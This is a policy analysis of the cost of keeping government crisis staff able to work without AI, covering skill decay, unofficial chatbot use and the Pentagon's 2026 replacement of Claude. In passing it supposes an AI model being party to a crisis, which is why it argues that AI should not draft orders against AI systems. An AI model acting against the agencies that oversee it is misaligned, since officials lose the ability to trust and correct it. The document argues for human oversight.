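Supporters of AI can point out that human officials are often slow and inconsistent. A report for ACUS, the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, lists weaknesses in human judgement, including racial and gender bias, susceptibility to persuasion and the problems of deciding in groups. Crootof and colleagues accept that algorithms are better than people at treating like cases alike. In an epidemic, one district might quarantine a whole household while the next quarantines only the sick person, and neither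 family would have an obvious way to find out why.

Using AI to draft legal orders could save a lot of time. If 2,000 people need quarantine orders and a lawyer spends thirty minutes on each, the work takes 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. If AI drafts the orders and an official spends five minutes on each, it takes about 21 shifts. Without that help, infectious people could go without orders for days, and others could remain in quarantine because nobody had time to review their cases.

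But consistency helps only if the rule is right. Robodebt treated people consistently, so it repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. A quarantine model might correctly identify everyone who had been on a certain train but miss that one of them needs hospital dialysis three times a week. Someone has to hear that person's objection and be able to change the order, which may take more than five minutes.

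AI can also improve consistency without making or drafting decisions. After officials sign their orders, a model could compare all 2,000 and flag similar cases with different outcomes. An official would then call the families concerned. If the model missed a case, nobody would be worse off than without the check. This use needs no fallback, because the orders remain valid if the model is down.

For most emergency orders, AI can research and draft as long as the agency keeps lawyers who can do both without it. A person should decide each case that takes away someone's liberty or property and should write the main reason in their own words. For an order against an AI system, AI should do none of the four tasks, because the model could be party to the crisis. Such orders will probably be rare enough for a small team to handle, provided its members still know how to research the law without AI.

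## What it costs to keep people able to work without AI

Most of the fallbacks described so far need people who can do a task by hand, and an agency has to pay those people even in years when the AI never fails. Staff are the largest cost, and they also need training and regular practice. Duplicate records and equipment, such as radios, printed directories and local copies of files, are fairly cheap to buy, but somebody has to keep them up to date.

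Finally, an agency gives up some speed or quality when staff practise on real work without AI, and the loss can be serious. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. At those rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 14 fewer cancers a year if it worked without AI one day in ten to keep its radiologists in practice. A crisis agency can avoid most of this loss, apart from the extra time, if staff do the work by hand first and then compare it with the AI's version before anyone acts.

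### A staffing example

Filling one post round the clock takes about 5.2 full-time employees, if each works about 1,700 of the year's 8,760 hours after holidays, sickness and training. Suppose a national crisis team needs six such posts: three to gather and confirm reports, one to keep the log, one to write the brief and one for a lawyer. The team would then need about 31 people. At $150,000 each, including pensions and office costs, they would cost roughly $4.6 million a year.

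The team pays for itself if the harm it averts, multiplied by the yearly chance of needing it, exceeds that cost:

Break-even harm = yearly cost ÷ yearly chance that a crisis and the loss of AI coincide

If the chance is 1%, the break-even harm is $4.6 million ÷ 0.01, or about $460 million. The US Department of Transportation has in recent years valued preventing one death at around $13 million, so $460 million is equivalent to saving about 35 lives.

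All these inputs are illustrative, and the 1% is the least certain. If a serious crisis happened every ten years and the AI failed in one of every ten, the annual chance would be 1%. If the AI failed in only one of every hundred, the chance would be 0.1% and the break-even harm would be $4.6 billion. Some crises would themselves disable the AI, which makes 1% the more plausible figure. The calculation also omits the benefits of the team's work in normal times, such as finding errors in the AI's briefs.

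A part-time reserve would greatly lower the break-even harm. If 31 people with other government jobs each practise for ten days, or 80 hours, a year, their 2,480 hours cost about $220,000 and the break-even harm falls to $22 million. Keeping six posts filled around the clock for FEMA's 30 days takes 4,320 hours. That requires 21 people working 48 hours a week, which leaves ten to replace anyone who is ill, cut off by blocked roads or needed in their usual job.

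The reserve would be slower to start and probably less skilled. The full-time team costs $4.4 million more a year, so it is worth choosing only if it would avert about $440 million more harm than the reserve. That seems unlikely for a team that writes a brief every few hours, but it is possible for one that handles emergency calls, where people could die while the reserve was driving in. An agency could also keep one post filled round the clock, for about $770,000, and have whoever is on duty start the work while the reserve travels. The post and the reserve together would cost about $1 million.

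### Bainbridge's argument

These figures are based on the assumption that staff can still do the work when the AI fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this may be false.

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which are often rare and abnormal. An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so the work needs more skill than usual. But the operator has had less practice, because the machine has been doing the routine work.

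An operator who takes over from an automated system also lacks a feel for what is happening. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel. A crisis officer who takes over from an AI in the middle of a flood has the same problem and needs time to read the log before deciding anything.

Supervising an automated system is poor practice for doing the work by hand. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on skills from when they ran it by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills.

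"Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. If that is right, keeping people able to take over gets more expensive as the AI improves. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them a simulator.

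### What happens to pilots' skills

Airlines have decades of experience with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 hours' flying experience, to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with and without automation. Their ability to read instruments and steer by hand was mostly intact, though few of them practised without any automatic guidance.

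The pilots had much more trouble with the mental work of flying. Only one of the 16 made no significant error when navigating without the flight computer. The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter and disabled the automatic warning. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty reading and strayed from their assigned altitude. Five never checked the other altimeters, which were working.

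Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may repeat a few familiar failures. They had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, performed worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. Managers who plan to rely on a veteran should therefore ask when that person last did the work by hand.

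### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The AI then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

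The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years of experience, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

AI may not have caused the whole drop. The two groups of patients differed, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections, including that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

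A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

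Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since they found no more growths with it than without it. Results also varied between doctors in ways the averages don't show, and six of the 13 found growths less often after the AI period than before it.

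*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline. Sánchez concludes that research has not yet established how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI may be.

### People who are still learning

Experiments outside medicine give stronger evidence that using AI can impair people's performance once it is removed, but they cover much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants GPT-5 while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. Those who had used it solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for people who had worked alone. The rules for excluding participants may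 have inflated that gap. A second experiment, with 585 people, fixed this issue and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

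New recruits who train with AI may never learn to work without it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI were worse at understanding code and finding errors in it, and they did not work significantly faster.

### What applies to crisis staff

The percentages from the colonoscopy and fractions studies don't apply to government crisis work. Colonoscopy is a repetitive visual task with results that researchers can count, whereas briefing ministers is varied work with no comparable measure. The people solving fractions were paid volunteers with nothing at stake.

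The difference between physical and mental skills probably applies to crisis work too. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* cites research showing that skills fade more when tasks are more mental and less physical. Nearly all crisis work is mental, since staff have to keep track of events, notice contradictions and decide what to do next. An officer may still write clear briefs but have lost the habit of asking why two reports disagree.

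Drills should include unfamiliar problems, such as a gauge that gives plausible but wrong readings. Agencies should also test how well staff work without AI, both before introducing it and every year afterwards, because the medical evidence is too mixed to predict how much skill staff will lose. *Flight rules for clinical AI* recommends similar checks for doctors. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its human graders regularly.

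### Paying to keep an old skill

In 2006 the US Navy stopped training its fleet in celestial navigation, which uses the angles of the sun and stars to find a ship's position. It resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011. In 2015 the Naval Academy restored brief lessons for its students because of the growing threat of cyberattacks, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). The deputy chairman of its navigation department said that computers were great but had no backup.

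The Naval Academy's lessons in navigating by the stars took very little time. Ocean Navigator describes them as a three-hour segment of a longer course. For a class of about 1,000, that is 3,000 hours of student time, or less than two people working full time for a year. But the segment did not teach the core work with a sextant, the instrument that measures the angles of stars above the horizon. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that even a skilled navigator using this method may be off by several miles, while GPS is accurate to within yards.

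Celestial navigation also needs equipment. Freshley and Overland (2016) noted in *Celestial Navigation Letter*, a proposal to Senator Joni Ernst, that Navy ships did not have to carry up-to-date paper charts. A navigator who found the ship's position from the stars might therefore have had no current chart to plot it on. The three-hour course would fail Shelby's test of a real fallback, which requires people who can do the work and who practise it.

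Hospitals keep paper procedures for computer failures. Ireland's Health Service Executive shut down its computers after a ransomware attack in May 2021, and its hospitals went back to pen and paper. They kept treating patients but cancelled many appointments. Restoring all the systems took about four months, so a fallback designed to last 30 days would have run out long before the systems were fully restored.

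There seems to be no published figure for the cost of the paper procedures alone. RTÉ's *Cost of HSE cyberattack reaches €70m* (2022) puts the cost of the attack at €70 million up to August 2022, while The Irish Times (2022) puts it at almost €100 million. Both cite the state auditor, who also found that the HSE would need almost €657 million over seven years to improve its cybersecurity. The HSE (2025) reports that it had invested about €102 million by June 2025.

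Before the attack, an outside company monitored the HSE's antivirus software only from 8am to 6pm, with someone on call at other times. The HSE has since introduced 24-hour monitoring. An agency that delays such spending until after a disaster can buy equipment quickly, but it will need much longer to rebuild a skill its staff have lost.

### When an agency cannot afford human checking

Some American officials doubt that they have enough staff even for human approval of AI decisions, which needs far fewer people than keeping a team able to work without AI. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because, after cuts to staff and contractors, "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*,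 reports that he wants AI agents to do the work and report back to people. He would give the agents minimal access and monitor the department's networks continuously.

Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view and supported keeping humans in the loop. Other officials described different controls. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building a central system to apply its rules to AI projects, and the State Department teaches new diplomats how they should and should not use AI. These controls may prevent some failures, but they don't ensure that an agency has staff who can do the work if the AI is unavailable.

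Rojas was speaking at a conference about his own department's resources. He wasn't discussing emergency orders or calls, or stating government policy. Still, a department that can't pay one person to check an AI's work is unlikely to pay a whole shift of people to do that work themselves.

AI may free some of the time that staff need for practice. Gray Barrett of the State Department estimated that its chatbot saves employees an average of about two hours a week. Over 46 working weeks, that comes to about 92 hours, more than the 80 hours each member of the part-time reserve would need. An agency could therefore set up a reserve without hiring anyone, if it had not already cut jobs to match the time saved.

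### Cheaper designs

The table compares ways to reduce the cost, using the same illustrative wages and 1% yearly chance as before. The estimates leave out equipment and the cost of running exercises.

| Design | Yearly cost | Break-even harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time team, six posts | $4.6 million | $460 million | Staff may have little real work to practise on |
| Minimum service, two posts | $1.5 million | $155 million | Most of the work stops |
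| Six posts shared by three agencies | $1.5 million each | $155 million each | All three may need the team at once |
| Retired staff on call: 31 people, 80 hours' practice and a $5,000 retainer each | $370,000 | $37 million | Their knowledge goes out of date |
| Existing six-post desk, one shift in ten without AI | $230,000 | $23 million | Work is slower on those shifts |
| Part-time reserve of 31 | $220,000 | $22 million | Staff take hours to arrive |

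A smaller minimum service could be two people who confirm the ten facts a minister needs most and leave other enquiries unanswered. This puts some of the burden on the people whose enquiries wait, which the agency's budget doesn't show.

A shared reserve of staff who can work without AI helps when a flood hits one region or a fault affects one agency. It doesn't work when an AI company that supplies all the agencies fails, because they all need the staff at once. Before sharing staff, agencies should therefore compare suppliers and agree whose work takes priority. They also need similar forms and procedures, or reserve staff will spend their first day learning where things are.

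Retired staff have done the work by hand, but some of their knowledge fades quickly. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 airline pilots in simulators. Eight were current, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months, and eight for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of the aircraft's automatic systems seemed especially likely to fade, and gathering and combining information seemed to suffer more than planning or communication. The groups were small, so the findings are tentative, but they suggest that a retired officer might still run a meeting well but need help with a new reporting system. The supply of retirees who have worked by hand will also shrink, because future retirees may have used AI for their whole careers.

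**Rotating AI-free shifts** keep current staff practiced at working without AI, so the fallback is available at once. The estimate in the table is based on the assumption that these shifts need 50% more staff. During a long failure, every shift would need those extra people, so the desk would still need a reserve.

The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence that alternating between work with and without AI preserves skill. The Polish doctors worked some days with AI and some without, and their unaided detection apparently fell. In the Japanese hospital, where only half the rooms had AI, detection did not decline over three years. An agency should therefore measure staff performance on AI-free shifts and schedule more of them if it drops.

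Staff also need to feel safe working more slowly. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in flight-monitoring systems. A crisis agency would create the same fear if it marked staff down for working more slowly during shifts without AI. The AI can keep running during those shifts where staff can't see it, and a supervisor can compare its results with theirs before the brief goes out. Weather services similarly run two kinds of model in parallel.

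AI-free shifts and a part-time reserve make a good combination for a national briefing team. Together they would cost about $450,000 a year on these figures, roughly a tenth of the cost of the full-time team.

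## How reliance grows through unofficial and unrecorded use

AI-free shifts don't preserve skills if the people working them use chatbots on their own phones. This is a form of dependency creep, which is growth in reliance on AI that nobody decided on or recorded. The agency's plan may still say that staff can do the work on paper without AI, even after they have come to rely on a model for it.

### Five routes

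Staff often bring AI in themselves. This use is unofficial, and often called "shadow AI", when the agency has not approved the tool or doesn't know about it. Suppose an analyst has to condense forty reports into a brief and pastes them into a free chatbot on a personal phone. The brief is good and takes one hour instead of three. The manager sees only the faster turnaround and starts to ask for a brief every hour. By the end of the year, the agency still hasn't bought an AI system, but nobody could keep to that schedule without AI.

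Reliance on approved tools can grow just as informally. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an American official who won't see staff about a piece of work unless they have "run it through AI at least once". The official wants them to learn a new skill, but a rule like this can make AI part of every task in an office without anyone changing the continuity plan.

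Suppliers add AI to software that agencies already own. An update to a mapping program might replace its fixed rules for grouping flood reports with a trained model. The product's name and contract stay the same, so nobody has a reason to review it.

Contractors may use AI in what they deliver. A consultancy could use a model to estimate how many residents of a flood zone can't drive, and hand over an evacuation plan that looks like any other document. If the plan needs revising overnight, the consultancy may need the model again. Even the contractor may not know what it depends on. Software companies subcontract and partner with each other so much that users may not be able to tell whose AI an application relies on, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

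Managers cut posts because AI has absorbed the work. For example, a desk of ten people might read incoming reports and need at least six of them to keep the service going without AI. If two people retire each year and the agency doesn't replace them because the AI handles the work well, the desk drops to four in the third year. It can then no longer run the service without AI, although nobody decided to give up that fallback.

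Emergency plans can also depend on AI. Staff who always find procedures by asking an assistant may not know which folder holds them. If the same assistant drafted the plan, it may have included steps that only work when the assistant is running, such as summarising overnight messages by 6 a.m. when there are too few staff to read them. Printing the plan lets staff find it without the assistant, but somebody still has to try following it without the assistant's help.

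### What surveys can and can't measure

There seems to be no published figure for unofficial AI use in government crisis teams, but surveys of wider groups suggest it could be common.

In January 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, published a survey of 938 people who worked in education, health, social work and emergency services. Of these, 45% knew of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, being used in their area of work, and 22% used it themselves. Only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance. Some of the users probably had no approval, though the survey doesn't show how many. The figures are nearly three years old, and AI use has grown a great deal since.

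A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 57% said they had presented AI's work as their own. Two thirds had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The survey covered employees in general, so the rates among civil servants could be quite different.

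Self-reporting can make such figures too low or too high. People may hide use that breaks the rules, especially if they doubt the survey is anonymous. They may also fail to report AI they don't recognise as AI, such as a transcription feature in their phone. But people who like AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Asking about colleagues, as the Turing survey did, makes it easier to answer honestly but doesn't show how many people use AI, since ten people can all know about the same user.

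An agency that wants better numbers could use **randomised response**, an old method for sensitive questions. Each employee privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. No single "yes" incriminates anyone, but the agency can still estimate the total:

Share using unapproved AI = (share answering "yes" − 0.5) ÷ 0.5

If 62% answer "yes", the estimate is 24%. But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 200 employees, the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 38%, so the method suits a large ministry better than a small crisis team.

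None of these numbers measures dependence. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to tidy emails might hardly notice losing it, while someone who uses it once a year to interpret an emergency statute might be unable to do that without it.

### Two official cases

In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were marked "for official use only", though none were classified. Automated security warnings flagged the uploads, and senior officials reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm.

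Gottumukkala's ChatGPT use was not quite unofficial, because he had special permission while his department blocked the tool for most other staff. CISA described his use as short-term and limited. The case mainly shows that a block can exempt senior officials, who handle some of the most sensitive material. The department's monitoring worked here, but it wouldn't have caught someone retyping a paragraph into a personal phone.

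A child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for a court that was deciding whether a child could safely stay at home. The child's father had reportedly used a doll for sexual purposes, but the report presented the doll as a sign that the parents were providing suitable toys. An investigation published by Victoria's information commissioner in September 2024 found that the report had played down the risk to the child, although this did not change the outcome of the case.

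The investigation also found, from network records rather than self-reporting, that nearly 900 employees, about 13% of the department's workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Some may only have been curious, and other employees may have used personal devices that the records missed. The commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools.

### Why bans often fail

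A ban on AI leaves the workload and the deadlines as they were, so staff still have a reason to use it. One US official told Vincent about paying for a personal Claude subscription and getting as much done at home in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official didn't say whether any of that was government work, but saving that much time would clearly tempt staff to use personal accounts for it. A ban may also make people hide their use, leaving the agency with less knowledge than before of what it depends on.

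Blocking AI can still be right where a leak or an invented fact would do serious harm, as in child protection. It works best when staff have another way to do the work.

| Measure | What it can reveal or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Keeps documents on systems the agency controls, and records use | Growing dependence on the approved tool |
| Inventory | AI that managers and suppliers know about | Personal phones, and features added since the last update |
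| Network logs | Visits to AI services from office computers | Home use, and AI inside permitted software |
| Amnesty for disclosure | Uses that staff would otherwise hide | People who don't trust the promise |
| Drill without AI | Whether staff can do the work | Which tool they had been using |

Approved tools have to be good enough to compete with the AI tools people have at home. The official with the Claude subscription complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, couldn't build agents or work inside an email inbox. A better official tool would probably draw some unofficial users back. It could also increase total reliance on AI, since more people would use it for more tasks, though the agency could at least see this happening.

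Agencies' AI inventories are often incomplete even for systems the agency has bought. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories in 2023 and found that 15 had missing or inaccurate information. In Britain, a parliamentary committee found that the government had published only 33 records under its transparency standard for algorithms by January 2025. An agency that relied on such a list to find unofficial use would miss most of it, because these lists were not meant for that purpose.

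No one appears to have published a test of an amnesty for unofficial AI use, but aviation offers a precedent. American pilots can report their own unintentional rule violations to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports. An agency could copy it by giving staff a month to say which AI tools they use and for which tasks, with a written promise not to punish anyone. The promise would need to exclude serious leaks. The agency should also avoid blocking every tool that staff disclose, or they will disclose very few in the next amnesty.

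### AI-free on paper

Unofficial use can leave a function unable to run without AI, even though the plan describes it as AI-free. Suppose the crisis team in the hospital case has switched off its AI service and is following its manual procedure, which assigns five tasks to five people.

| Task in the plan | How someone does it on the night |
|---|---|
| Take reports by telephone | Records the calls and lets a phone app write the notes |
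| Keep the log | Asks the spreadsheet's built-in assistant to merge duplicates |
| Write the brief | Pastes the log into a public chatbot for a first draft |
| Check the legal powers | Asks the same chatbot which statute applies |
| Look for omissions | Gives the brief to the chatbot and asks what is missing |

An auditor reading the plan would find five trained people and no AI. But if the chatbot goes down, three of them lose their usual method at once. The model that drafted the brief would also check it for omissions. Each person may consider their own use a small convenience and assume the other four are working by hand.

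Even when the rate of AI use is low, a team is likely to include at least one user. If each member of a six-person team independently has a 22% chance of using AI, the rate in the old Turing survey, the chance that at least one of them does is 77% (1 − 0.78^6). In practice, colleagues copy each other's habits, so some teams will have no users and others will have several.

A drill can expose this reliance if staff leave their phones outside and work on laptops with no internet connection or AI features. If a brief that normally takes forty minutes now takes two hours, the team has probably been getting help. The supervisor should then make clear that nobody is in trouble and ask what the help was, because the answer will show which skill the team needs to practise.

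### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The best-documented withdrawal from an AI model began at the Pentagon in February 2026. Claude was officially approved there, but its use had grown faster than leaders realised.

Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Claude mostly summarised intelligence reports and picked out relevant information, and it could not fire a weapon. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, began to worry after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026 that an outage or a refusal by the model could put troops at risk in the next operation. He told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the department's leaders saw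 that they might depend on one supplier "without another alternative".

The department didn't know how far that dependence went. Defense One (2026) reported that the department was asking its commands to describe how much they used Anthropic's tools. Somebody must have approved each system that contained Claude, but apparently nobody had counted them all.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon got six months to phase out Claude. The order came on the eve of the war with Iran, and the military kept using Claude during the war. Breaking Defense reported how the deadline then changed.

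| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban and a six-month phase-out | 27 August |
| 6 March | A memo to senior leaders allows 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order, less than a page long | 29 September |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to report all uses by 1 August | 1 September for its contractors |

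The laboratory sent its July notice when 98 of the 180 days had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier. Each level of the organisation seems to have needed time to write its own version of the order it received. An agency could write these orders in advance and leave the product name blank.

The March memo said exemptions would be considered only for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists", and only with a plan to reduce the risk, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. That condition is very close to the definition of an irreducible dependency, so the number of exemptions would be a useful measure of how many such dependencies the Pentagon had. That number does not seem to be public. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that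 the memo told officials to give priority to systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. It isn't clear how many of those systems contained Claude.

### Replacing the model and retraining the people

A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that replacing Claude with another model was simple. But the new model needed security approval. Jeans and Stone of Reuters also reported in March that Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained several prompts and workflows built with Claude. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so somebody has to test each one again.

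*Scientific American* warned that retraining people would take much longer than changing the software. Staff who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed a second look. Lauren Kahn, who ran the aircraft experiments on automation bias, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. For example, officers may have learned that one model often garbles map references. If its successor gets the references right but confuses units with similar names, they may check the references carefully and not notice that the unit is wrong.

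Many users didn't want to switch. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some were delaying and others were preparing to return to Claude, because they expected the dispute to end. They resisted despite orders from the defence secretary, which suggests that a civilian agency might achieve little by emailing staff a ban on chatbots.

Forecasts of how long it would take to replace Claude varied widely. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Users quoted in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* thought retraining tools, rebuilding connections and retesting everything could take a year and a half. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did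 not depend on any single supplier of language models.

The removal took about seven months. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. 정 writes that the removal finished about two months after the original target of late August because of the number of systems that contained Claude. The dates suggest a shorter delay, since 5 October was 39 days after the first deadline and six days after the last one.

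In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1.

Officials have described the switch as a success. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found the xAI model Grok much faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said there had been no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to present the switch favourably, since Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells the system. Nobody seems to have published a count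 of errors or delays during the change. The claim is plausible, but a missed detail in an intelligence summary might never have been noticed.

The pace of the removal is worrying for crisis planning, even if it went smoothly. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it tested alternatives and could move its deadline when it needed to, but an agency whose model is under suspicion may have to stop using it the same day. Users of Fable 5 had no notice when the government's export order took effect in June.

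### What the case suggests about working without AI

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and with some whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Its experience shows how hard it is to switch models, but gives only limited evidence of how hard it would be to work without any. Michael now wants several suppliers on the same terms and thinks it is a mistake to rely on one model. Having several makes it much easier to withstand a dispute with one company, but not a failure that affects all the models.

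The remaining dependence may be large. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At the old rate, planning that many strikes every day would take 700 people, working in 14 parallel teams of 50. These are a vendor's figures, and he did not say whether the plans were equally good. But if the figures are roughly right, a reserve of a few dozen people could not keep up that pace by hand.

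Without AI, commanders would have to plan far fewer strikes and choose them more slowly. For some missions that might be acceptable, or even an improvement. The Pentagon could measure how much of the work staff can complete without AI by having one headquarters plan a day's operations with every model switched off.

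## Current rules and the disagreement over acceptable reliance

A headquarters that tried to work for a day without AI and failed would probably not have broken any rule. Governments regulate how AI systems behave and how organisations recover from disruption. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez examined both kinds of law and found none that requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

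### What the rules require

Civilian agencies in the United States follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of emergency services.

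Agencies must test high-impact AI, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They also need a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". They must have a plan to stop using the AI if it performs badly, but none of these rules requires them to plan how they would do the work afterwards. A federal flood desk could meet the fail-safe requirement with a switch that turns the AI off, even if its staff could not then handle all the reports.

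An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Officials could most easily make that case for urgent work, so the functions that matter most in a crisis may be the most likely to get a waiver. OMB also exempts intelligence agencies and small pilot projects. Its definition of an AI system leaves out common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, so the rules may not cover the "summarise" button an officer uses to write a brief.

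Agencies can also read "principal basis" narrowly. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes screening job applicants. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks AI is unlikely to count as high-impact when it supports the evaluation of applicants. A crisis team could similarly argue that AI only drafts its brief and an official makes the decision.

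The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it ranks emergency calls or sets priorities for sending crews. Such systems must be robust, but backups are optional, since the Act provides that robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. Even if backups were compulsory, the duty would fall mainly on the company that builds the system, which could use a second copy of the same model as the backup.

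Continuity standards for hospitals, power and banking are older and stricter, but an organisation can comply with them and still depend on AI.

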